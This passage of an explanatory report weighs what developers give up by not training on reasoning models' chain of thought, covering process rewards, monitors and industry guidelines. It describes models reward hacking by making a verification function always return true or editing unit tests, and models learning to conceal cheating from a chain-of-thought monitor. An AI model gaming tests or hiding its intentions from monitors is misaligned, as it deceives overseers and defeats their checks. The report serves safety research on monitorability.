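# The capability cost of leaving chain of thought unoptimized

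## What it means to leave a chain of thought unoptimized

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers a question or acts on a task. The chain of thought helps the model solve problems it would get wrong if it answered at once, and people can inspect it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a model at OpenAI whose task was to repair a small code repository. The model wrote in its chain of thought that a genuine solution looked hard, and that it could get past the tests by making a verification function always return true. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring. The researchers caught it because a second model, called a monitor, was reading the chain of thought.

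Some developers leave the chain of thought unoptimized, meaning they don't reward or penalize it in training, so that it stays useful for catching such behaviour. Rewarding the text might have produced a model that solves more tasks, costs less to run or suits its users better. The capability cost is any performance, efficiency or product quality the developer gives up by leaving the chain of thought unoptimized.

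### How training shapes the reasoning anyway

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. One round goes as follows:

1. The model receives a task $x$, say a repository in which some tests fail.
2. It samples a chain of thought $c$ with probability $\pi_\theta(c \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights.
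3. It samples an answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$. For an agent, $y$ includes the actions, and stretches of reasoning alternate with them.
4. A reward $R(y)$ scores the answer: 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail. This is an outcome reward, and $c$ does not appear in it.
5. The update adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward.

The standard formula for the direction of that update is

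$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R(y) - b)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $b$ is a baseline, for instance the mean reward over several attempts at the same task. When an attempt beats the baseline, the update makes both $c$ and $y$ more likely. When it falls short, both become less likely. The reward takes no account of what $c$ contains, yet the same number multiplies the term for $c$ and the term for $y$.

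Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and gets three right. The baseline is 3/8, so each right attempt gets a weight of +5/8 and each wrong one −3/8. If all three right attempts checked a sign halfway through and the others did not, training makes checking more common, even though nobody rewarded it directly. If a verbal habit appears at the same rate in right and wrong attempts, the weights cancel on average, so training doesn't systematically make the habit more or less common.

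So every chain of thought in a model trained this way is under some optimization pressure. Calling it "unoptimized" means only that the reward includes no score computed from the reasoning itself. If we write the full reward as $R(y) + \lambda S(c)$, where $S(c)$ is any such score and $\lambda$ is its weight, the chain of thought is unoptimized when $\lambda = 0$. The score $S(c)$ could be credit for each valid step, a deduction when a monitor flags the reasoning, a mark for readability, or minus the number of tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model writes one at a time).

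*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, compares the chain of thought to a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Training doesn't supervise either one directly, but shapes both through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. So a chain of thought, like the activations, may contain things that training teaches the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

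Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a chain of thought can yield useful information. The first, necessity, is that on hard enough tasks the model cannot reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. The second, propensity, is that models tend to reason in the open even when they do not need to. Korbak and colleagues consider propensity less robust, since a training signal that favours hiding or skipping steps could override it. They do not regard the text as a complete record of the computation, but monitoring only requires it to be informative.

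Korbak and colleagues describe several ways a developer with $\lambda = 0$ can still shape the chain of thought by accident. The same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for answers that look good can also encourage reasoning that looks good. If human raters see the reasoning while they judge answers, their preferences about reasoning influence the reward model (a model that predicts human ratings), and that influence remains even when the reward model later scores answers alone. A developer that uses a monitor to find and patch flaws in its training tasks may, over many runs, be selecting for hacks that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues worried about this effect from their own patches, though they had found no evidence of it.

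It is not settled whether indirect pressure raises or lowers monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the monitor reads. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. At OpenAI, they found that better pretraining and some architectural changes increase what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over its reasoning. They call both measures imperfect but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues more hopefully that reinforcement learning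 on checkable answers can also produce monitorable reasoning. Either way, leaving $S(c)$ out of the reward does not guarantee a chain of thought that a monitor can use.

The converse fails too, because some versions of $S(c)$ are designed to make the text more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much it reveals about what the model will produce. The reward needs no labels or monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, through compression, through training to evade a monitor, and through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. Those chains of thought still count as optimized on the definition used here, because "unoptimized" refers to how a developer trained the model, not to how monitorable its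 reasoning turned out to be.

### Why developers hold back, and what tempts them

Developers leave a chain of thought unoptimized because a reward on the text may change the text without changing the behaviour. In OpenAI's frontier training run, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the instances of two widespread hacks, while a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. If the reward depends on such a monitor, a model can score well either by not cheating or by not writing that it is about to cheat. With enough training, a model in Baker and colleagues' experiments learned to cheat without writing about it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that a monitor of any kind may work early in training but miss reward hacking later on. Korbak and colleagues consider it an open research question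 how much optimization pressure a chain of thought can take before this happens.

Against this, Baker and colleagues list three incentives to score the reasoning anyway.

People like to see how a model arrived at its answer, but any text shown to users has to comply with the company's usage policies. If someone asks for help with a dangerous chemical, the model may go over forbidden material in its reasoning before it decides to refuse. Training the chain of thought to comply would fix this, but it might also teach the model to hide harmful intentions. A fairly good alternative is to leave the chain of thought unchanged and have a second model write a summary for the user. OpenAI now does this. Its November 2026 *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as the content that users normally see. OpenAI has another motive for hiding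 the raw text, because outsiders could use it to train their own models.

**Alignment.** Training against a monitor may produce a model that is more capable and seems better behaved, though Baker and colleagues expect developers to have trouble telling real improvement from concealment. Korbak and colleagues still take the incentive to train this way seriously. Process supervision, which rewards the steps of the reasoning as well as the result, might lead a model to reason in safer ways. It might also let developers train on tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. On such tasks $R(y)$ is a poor guide, and a developer that won't use $c$ in training has little else to go on.

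A developer can save money and time on producing tokens by training the model to reason more briefly, or by switching to an architecture that does more computation per token and so needs fewer of them. Either change leaves a monitor less reasoning to read. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues had not yet found this to be a problem but were watching for it.

Summaries remove much of the first incentive. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers can find substitutes as easily for better performance or lower running costs, and they introduce the idea of a tax at this point.

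### Three costs with one name

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the sacrifices a developer makes to keep its models monitorable, such as deploying slightly weaker models or paying more for inference (running the finished model). They cite a source for the term and apply it to the choice not to put strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought. But their examples cover at least three separate decisions, and a developer can make any one of them without the others.

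In the sense most relevant to this report, leaving a chain of thought unoptimized means not scoring the content of the reasoning during training. If a process reward or a monitor's penalty would have produced a better model, the developer ends up with a worse one by not using it, though that model need not cost more to run.

Having a model reason for longer is different from leaving its chain of thought unoptimized. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitorability improves as models reason at greater length. This result comes from the same research as *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposed a suite of tests for monitorability. A developer might therefore set a model's reasoning effort, which governs how long it reasons, higher than the task needs. This uses more tokens on every query but requires no change to the reward, so a company could do it even with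 a model whose reasoning it had scored heavily during training.

The remaining decision is about architecture. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers as the model computes each token. The model can feed a late result into an early layer only by writing a token and reading it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. Other designs let the model carry out more steps internally. Such a model's chain of thought could be completely unoptimized, with $\lambda = 0$ throughout, and still contain very little reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning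 for long serial work, all else equal, until other methods of inspection give similar insight. A developer that follows this advice gives up any gains from the other designs.

In addition to all of these, running the monitors takes compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, for a system that checks actions and activations as well as chains of thought.

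### Putting the cost into numbers

There are two natural ways to define the capability cost. Let $P_u(C)$ be the performance a developer reaches with an amount of computation $C$ when it leaves the chain of thought unoptimized, and $P_o(C)$ the performance it reaches with the same amount when it adds the best available $S(c)$. The performance gap at equal compute is

$$\Delta(C) = P_o(C) - P_u(C).$$

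The other definition fixes the performance and compares the bills. If $C_u(p)$ and $C_o(p)$ are the amounts of compute that the two approaches need to reach performance $p$, the compute ratio is

$$\rho(p) = \frac{C_u(p)}{C_o(p)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the optimized model solves 74% of a benchmark and the unoptimized one 71%, a gap of 3 points. If each doubling of compute raises the unoptimized model's score by 6 points, it can catch up with about 1.4 times the compute. If a doubling adds only 1 point, catching up takes about 8 times the compute. In general, the compute multiplier is $\rho \approx 2^{\Delta/s}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in points and $s$ is the number of points gained per doubling, so the compute needed to close the same gap can vary widely between benchmarks.

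The gap shrinks towards zero on an easy benchmark where both models score near the maximum, whatever the real difference between them. The ratio is undefined if no affordable amount of compute brings the unoptimized model up to $p$. It must also be clear whether "compute" refers to training or inference. For example, a length penalty may halve the tokens per answer without changing accuracy. At equal training compute, a developer that omits the penalty then loses no accuracy but pays twice as much for inference. To measure product quality, $P$ can be a user rating instead of a benchmark score.

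Both definitions give a gross figure, because they assume that the developer gives up $S(c)$ and does nothing else about it. In practice it will look for a substitute. The net cost is

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \Delta - r + k$$

where $r$ is what the substitute recovers and $k$ is what it costs, in the same units as $\Delta$. With summaries, $r$ is most of the value that users would have had from readable reasoning, and $k$ covers the second model's tokens and the extra delay. For reward hacking, a developer can repair the flawed task instead of penalizing the reasoning that gave the hack away, which is what OpenAI's researchers did in their frontier run. There $k$ is largely engineering time. A sensible developer uses a substitute only when $r$ exceeds $k$, so the net cost should come out at or below the gross one. An experiment that compares training with and without $S(c)$, and tries no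 substitute, measures the gross cost.

### What developers say they do

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the safety documentation it believes should be in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader is a language model that reads a transcript and produces a score for the reward, so a grader that never receives $c$ cannot supply an $S(c)$. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists this guideline's heading as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". Following such a rule takes some care, since graders did see the reasoning in parts of OpenAI's earlier training, as Redwood Research's *A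 review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and OpenAI expects them to change with experience. A restriction on what graders can see would also not obviously forbid a length penalty, which needs only a token count. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Those evaluations could detect damage from sources that a rule about graders does not cover.

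In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and deployment. Several researchers from Anthropic and several from Google DeepMind signed the paper, but the signatories wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Korbak and colleagues do not call for an absolute ban on scoring the reasoning. They accept that a developer might reasonably choose process supervision if it greatly improved alignment and only slightly harmed monitorability.

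The Frontier Model Forum turned much of this into recommended industry norms on January 27, 2026. It recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice" and, where appropriate, avoid training them for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. This is looser than OpenAI's rule, since it would seem to allow a process reward meant only to make answers more accurate. The Forum also says that process supervision may turn out to be the right choice even if it degrades monitorability. It suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capible but its reasoning much harder to read, which would mean accepting some loss of capability, though the Forum doesn't estimate how much. Its brief does not report what member companies do in their own training runs, so it can't be read as Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's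 policy.

DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights for anyone to download, has described scoring the chain of thought directly. When it trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, part of the reward rose with the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This part of the reward is a clear example of $S(c)$, and DeepSeek added it to make the reasoning easier to read.

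## Rewarding correct reasoning steps as well as correct answers

Unlike DeepSeek's language reward, most proposals for scoring a chain of thought are meant to make the model solve more problems. An outcome reward treats every step of an attempt alike, so training makes a wrong step more likely if the attempt succeeds and a good step less likely if it fails. A process reward scores each step individually, so a model might learn more from each attempt. A developer that leaves the chain of thought unoptimized gives up this possible gain.

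Suppose a shop buys 40 mugs at 3 dollars each, then sells three quarters of them at 5 dollars each and the rest at 2 dollars each. The profit is 50 dollars, but a model makes a mistake in step 4 of its five-step solution and answers 60. Before it starts, the model has a 3/8 chance of solving the problem, so the baseline is 3/8 and this failed attempt gets a weight of −3/8.

| Step | What the model writes | Correct so far? | Weight from outcome reward | Chance of success after the step | Progress |
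|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 × 3 = 120 spent | yes | −3/8 | 4/8 | +1/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 of 40 = 30 mugs | yes | −3/8 | 5/8 | +1/8 |
| 3 | 30 × 5 = 150 earned | yes | −3/8 | 6/8 | +1/8 |
| 4 | 10 × 2 = 30 earned | no | −3/8 | 0 | −6/8 |
| 5 | 150 + 30 − 120 = 60 | no | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward discourages the three good steps as strongly as the mistake in step 4. A process reward could use the yes-or-no labels in the third column or the progress in the last column, which is how much each step changes the chance of success. Either would encourage steps 1 to 3, but only progress would penalize step 4 alone, since step 5 does its arithmetic correctly on a wrong number.

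A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model works out how many face masks someone uses in two days. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplies by two and gets the right answer. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces that false statement along with the rest of the solution.

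Over enough attempts, many of these mistakes cancel out, since step 1 also appears in solutions that succeed and the slip in step 4 appears mostly in failures. To see how much averaging this takes, write $A_h$ for the progress made at step $h$ of a solution with $H$ steps. If the baseline $b$ is the chance of success at the start, the progress adds up to the outcome weight:

$$R - b = A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_H$$

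The last column of the table sums to −3/8. An outcome reward gives each step this whole sum, although the step contributed only its own $A_h$. If the steps matter about equally, each accounts for roughly $1/H$ of the variance in the sum, which is a fifth for the mug problem and 1% for an agent that takes a hundred actions. The rest is noise when judging that step, and training needs more attempts to average it away. Working out which steps deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

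So rewarding only the outcome mainly makes training slower. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that if the process reward is the model's own progress, computed exactly, the average update is the same as with the outcome reward alone. A process reward can change the result of training only if it adds information from another source, or if the model would otherwise never find a correct solution to learn from.

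### How a model learns to score steps

Developers usually get step scores from a process reward model, a language model trained to read a partial solution and rate the latest step. The main difficulty is finding labels to train it on.

Uesato and colleagues had human annotators compare a model's solution with a reference solution and mark the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. After unreliable annotations were discarded, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected a far larger dataset, PRM800K. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes it as 800,000 step labels on GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Such labelling is slow and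 expensive, particularly when the annotators need to be good at mathematics.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model finish the solution several times from that point. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations.
3. Compare each final answer with the known correct answer.
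4. Label the step good if at least one continuation succeeded. A softer version uses the share that succeeded.

This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. Wang and colleagues also labelled 160 steps by hand, and the automatic labels matched 86% of these when each step had four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, probably because a continuation can reach the right answer from a bad step. In the mug problem, a single continuation that corrected the slip would be enough to label step 4 good. The method also uses a lot of computation, since each step needs its own batch of continuations.

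Later work has looked for better labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) favours tree search, which systematically explores many branching continuations. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding that a language model asked to judge steps produces better training data than sampled continuations. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language.

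It is also possible to do without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a reward model only on whether complete solutions were right, and sets up the model so that scores for the parts fall out of it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes the score for each token as a log-likelihood ratio. In symbols, with a scaling constant $\beta$,

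$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(c_t \mid x, c_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_t \mid x, c_{<t})}$$

where $c_t$ is the token, $c_{<t}$ is the reasoning before it, $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy from before its training. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the sum of the $r_t$ predicts whether the answer was correct. A token gets a high score if the reward model has come to find it more likely than the reference model does.

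PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards; Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating such a reward model while the main model trains. It needs only outcome labels and adds the token scores to the ordinary outcome reward, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). This still optimizes the chain of thought in the sense used here, because the scores depend on the text. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a weakness in the approach. The reward model learns from totals over whole solutions but then has to score unfinished ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization* cites a theoretical analysis in which such token scores fitted the training data well but often generalized poorly.

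### Picking the best answer puts no pressure on the reasoning

Many of the good results for process reward models come from ranking solutions. The model writes, say, 256 solutions to a problem, the process reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Ranking doesn't update the model's weights, so it puts no optimization pressure on the chain of thought. A developer with $\lambda = 0$ can therefore use it, provided they don't train the model on the selected solutions.

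Lightman and colleagues had a reward model trained on step labels pick solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. According to Wang and colleagues, it clearly beat a reward model trained on outcomes at the same task. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K solutions are too short for step scores to help much.

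Their rankings fit this explanation. Three models of 34 to 70 billion parameters each wrote 256 solutions per problem. Choosing among the solutions by step scores instead of a whole-solution score raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points on a 500-problem subset of MATH and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K. Setlur and colleagues used step scores to search through partial solutions and drop the weak ones early. They report more than 8% higher accuracy than ranking finished solutions with an outcome-trained reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times better compute efficiency.

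A developer who leaves the chain of thought unoptimized can still get these gains by sampling more solutions, so none of these figures belong in an estimate of what the developer loses. In the terms of the previous section, the gains are part of $r$, what a substitute recovers, and the extra solutions are part of $k$, which is considerable at 256 solutions per question.

A reward model that ranks solutions well won't necessarily train a model well either, because the model changes in response to the scores and may begin to write solutions that the reward model has never seen. After Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on step scores, choosing among its solutions by those scores gave 41.1% on the MATH subset, while a majority vote gave 42.3%. Before training, choosing by score had given 37.3% and the vote 35.1%. They conclude that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise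 the improved model. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that process reward models should be judged by their effect on the model being trained.

### What training on step scores gained

To train on step scores, a developer rewards the model after each step, either in addition to or instead of rewarding it at the end of the solution. Three studies from 2022 to 2024 show how much this helped. All three used models much weaker than those of 2026 and scored steps in the models' visible answers, not in a separate chain of thought.

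Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, starting from a version already trained to imitate human solutions. In each round, they sampled many candidates from the model and trained it on the best ones. One run kept solutions whose final answer was right. Another used a process reward model trained on the human step labels, sampling 96 possible next steps at a time and continuing from the one it scored highest. When the trained models gave a single answer to each problem, the first got 35.0% of problems wrong and the second 34.4%.

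A third run did better than both, with 31.2% errors. It kept the solutions that scored highest with a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. That reward model read the reasoning in order to score it, so the third run used an $S(c)$. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues infer that it had learned to check the steps because that was easier than working out the answer. Going without an $S(c)$ raised the error rate by 3.8 points in this experiment, though most of the gain from using one needed no step labels.

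In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues compared step-by-step rewards with a single reward at the end, but the single reward also came from a model that read the whole solution. The gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points therefore measure the benefit of scoring steps separately. They don't include any gain from replacing a plain answer check with a model that reads the text.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Compared with | Accuracy without step rewards | Accuracy with step rewards |
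|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B model, GSM8K | answer check | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | whole-solution score | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | whole-solution score | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | whole-solution score | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, MATH | whole-solution score | 31.3% | 33.0% |

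By late 2024, these modest results had led to doubts about the approach. Setlur and colleagues estimated that automatically labelled process rewards usually gave gains of 1 to 2%, and argued that earlier work had rewarded the wrong quantity. Math-Shepherd's labels estimate how likely a solution is to succeed after a given step, so a pointless step taken from a promising position scores well. Rewarding progress, meaning the change in the likelihood of success, avoids this because a pointless step gets no reward.

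The model's own progress adds nothing to an outcome reward on average, so Setlur and colleagues measured progress with a different model, which they call a prover. The prover tries to finish a partial solution, and each step's reward depends on how much the step changed the prover's chance of success. A very strong or very weak prover is no use, because it succeeds or fails from almost any starting point and so gives nearly every step a score of zero. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

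The weight on each step combines both sources:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ is the problem plus the solution so far, $a_h$ is the next step, $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the model in training succeeds after taking that step, $A^{\mu}$ is the progress that the prover $\mu$ gets from it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Setlur and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the prover's progress so that they didn't have to run the prover on every step during training.

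Setlur and colleagues tried this on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained on MATH. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the models reached a given accuracy about six times faster. (The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures of over 6% and five to six times.) The 2B model was the best prover for both sizes. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to exploration. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, while theirs still encourages the steps that made progress, so the model keeps trying promising openings on problems it can't yet solve. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained 2B model was less likely to find a correct solution than it had been before reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar.

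The factor of six is a ratio of training iterations, not the compute ratio $\rho$. It appears to exclude the sampling needed to build the reward model, so the saving in total compute would be smaller.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

DeepSeek knew this work well, since several of the researchers behind *Math-Shepherd* were at the company. It still decided against process rewards for its reasoning model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company gives three reasons:

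- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up uses computation and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they required. The company gives no figures for this comparison and says the failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. Its experience is still the most relevant available because it comes from a large training run with long chains of thought.

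DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, is some evidence that a frontier developer can manage without scoring individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Every token in an attempt got the same weight, though attempts could run to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536. This makes the training signal very noisy, but averaging over many attempts reduces the noise, and the run used 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in all. The model also started to check and revise its own work without any direct reward for doing so.

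The hacking that DeepSeek worried about has turned up repeatedly. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found models earning process rewards with nonsense text or unnecessary steps. When a model collects a reward for each step, ten trivial steps earn more than one difficult one. The study's fixes limit how much reward a model can collect this way. PURE, a method described in the post-training survey, scores a solution by its worst step, so adding steps doesn't raise the score.

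*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a more recent case. Researchers trained a model to critique other models' answers, rewarding it for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it began repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. A short experiment would have missed this, which matters because frontier runs are long. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that using a learned model to judge steps brings back opportunities for gaming that automatic answer checks had removed.

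Some attempts fail even without reward hacking. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of process reward on linear algebra and logical inference, with models of three sizes. The researchers split the reasoning into steps in different ways, rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and took scores from a language model, fixed rules and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards helped. When the researchers could find a plausible reward at all, it suited only one of the two kinds of task, which is close to DeepSeek's first two complaints.

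### Long tasks with many actions

The case for process rewards should be strongest for agents, which may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls credit assignment and process-level supervision the field's central technical problem. It gives the example of an agent saving a note to memory that may prove useful only much later, when the credit for writing the note is hard to separate from the credit for the step that used it. *ProCredit* (2026) adds that a single final reward does not reflect how much progress an unsuccessful attempt made. Yet *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) observes that agents in such settings typically learn from the final outcome alone.

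Good step scores are also harder to get here. One can check a line of algebra, but whether an agent was right to open a particular file may depend on what it finds there. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers generally have to estimate an action's value from how the task turns out.

Researchers have tried several ways of rewarding individual steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how much each step contributed after the result of an attempt is known. AgentPRM, as summarized in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), scores each action by how promising it is and how much progress it makes. *TRCA* (2026) uses a rubric to produce step-level rewards, and the model learns mainly from these. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025),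 PRIME also applies to agents, but only on tasks that simply succeed or fail.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that combines two estimates of how good a decision was, one from the result of the whole attempt and one from comparing individual steps. The weight given to each estimate changes from step to step, depending on how unlikely the model's output was. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method had the highest average success rates of those tested on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It needed no separate reward model and almost no extra computation.

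Not all of these gains should count as a cost of leaving the chain of thought unoptimized. For an agent, the answer $y$ includes the actions, so a developer can reward a useful search query or a passing test halfway through a task without scoring the reasoning that led to it. A developer could also restart the model several times from partway through an attempt, count how often it succeeds, and credit the preceding step accordingly. This would require extra sampling, but no grader would read the text, so a rule like OpenAI's would seem to allow it. Because this method estimates the model's own progress, the argument from Setlur and colleagues implies that it changes the noise in training but not the average direction.

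Other cases are less clear. The mixing method takes its rewards from outcomes, but the probability of the model's text affects how it distributes them. A critic that reads the reasoning in hindsight does score the chain of thought, even if it is also given the outcome. Researchers would need to compare the best step rewards that use only actions and results with the best that also use the reasoning to find out how much capability an agent loses when its chain of thought is left unoptimized. The comparisons above usually use plain outcome rewards as the baseline, which makes the loss look larger than it is.

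### How much a developer might be giving up

In the mathematics studies, training on step scores seems to raise accuracy by about half a point to 7 points, with most results at the lower end. Uesato and colleagues' gain of 3.8 points is in the same range, and should be counted because their reward model, though trained on outcomes, reads the solution. The one strong result on sample efficiency is Setlur and colleagues' five- to sixfold improvement. These are gross figures for models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics.

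Step scores may help frontier models less, partly because outcome rewards may work better on large models. DeepSeek's early runs on a 7B model and a 16B model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models of 32B and above improved substantially. (A 7B model specialized in mathematics did improve in a separate run.) If small models have more trouble learning from outcomes, experiments on them will overstate how much step scores help large ones. A gain in one family of models is also weak evidence about others. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites a 2025 finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models didn't.

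Reasoning has also changed since PRM800K, where solutions in one sample averaged 7.7 steps and mistakes usually went uncorrected. A modern chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the model may try an idea, abandon it when it fails and go back. A reward for correct steps would penalize the failed idea even if trying it was the quickest way to the answer. Progress rewards handle this better, but Setlur and colleagues found that they depend on a prover that is neither too weak nor too strong. The team did not update its prover during training.

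The main reason to expect a larger benefit from rewarding steps is that frontier models now work on much longer tasks, where the outcome is weaker evidence about any one step and each attempt takes more compute. A sixfold reduction in attempts on such tasks would save a lot of compute, even after subtracting what the reward model uses. However, Setlur and colleagues found that reduction on problems with short solutions and answers that a program could check.

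## Penalizing reasoning that a monitor flags

Rewarding correct steps makes a model better at reasoning but does little to stop it from reasoning its way to a cheat. The obvious remedy for a developer that already runs a monitor on the chain of thought is to withhold the reward whenever the monitor flags the reasoning, so the model has to look for a proper solution.

### What the penalty gained at OpenAI

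Baker and colleagues tried this on a non-frontier agent, using the same kind of coding tasks as OpenAI's frontier run. Each task was a small codebase with some failing unit tests, and the agent earned its reward by making every test pass. The researchers deliberately made it possible for the agent to edit the tests and the testing framework, but instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test at the end but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits to the tests and framework. This misses some cheats, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. The researchers' reading of the attempts suggested that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

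The baseline agent earned reward only for passing the tests, and it cheated more as training went on. The monitor, GPT-4o, read the agent's chain of thought but not its actions, yet halfway through training it flagged nearly all of the cheating. Baker and colleagues withheld the actions to draw conclusions about the reasoning alone, though they say a monitor in practice would more naturally see both.

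The other agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Its reward was

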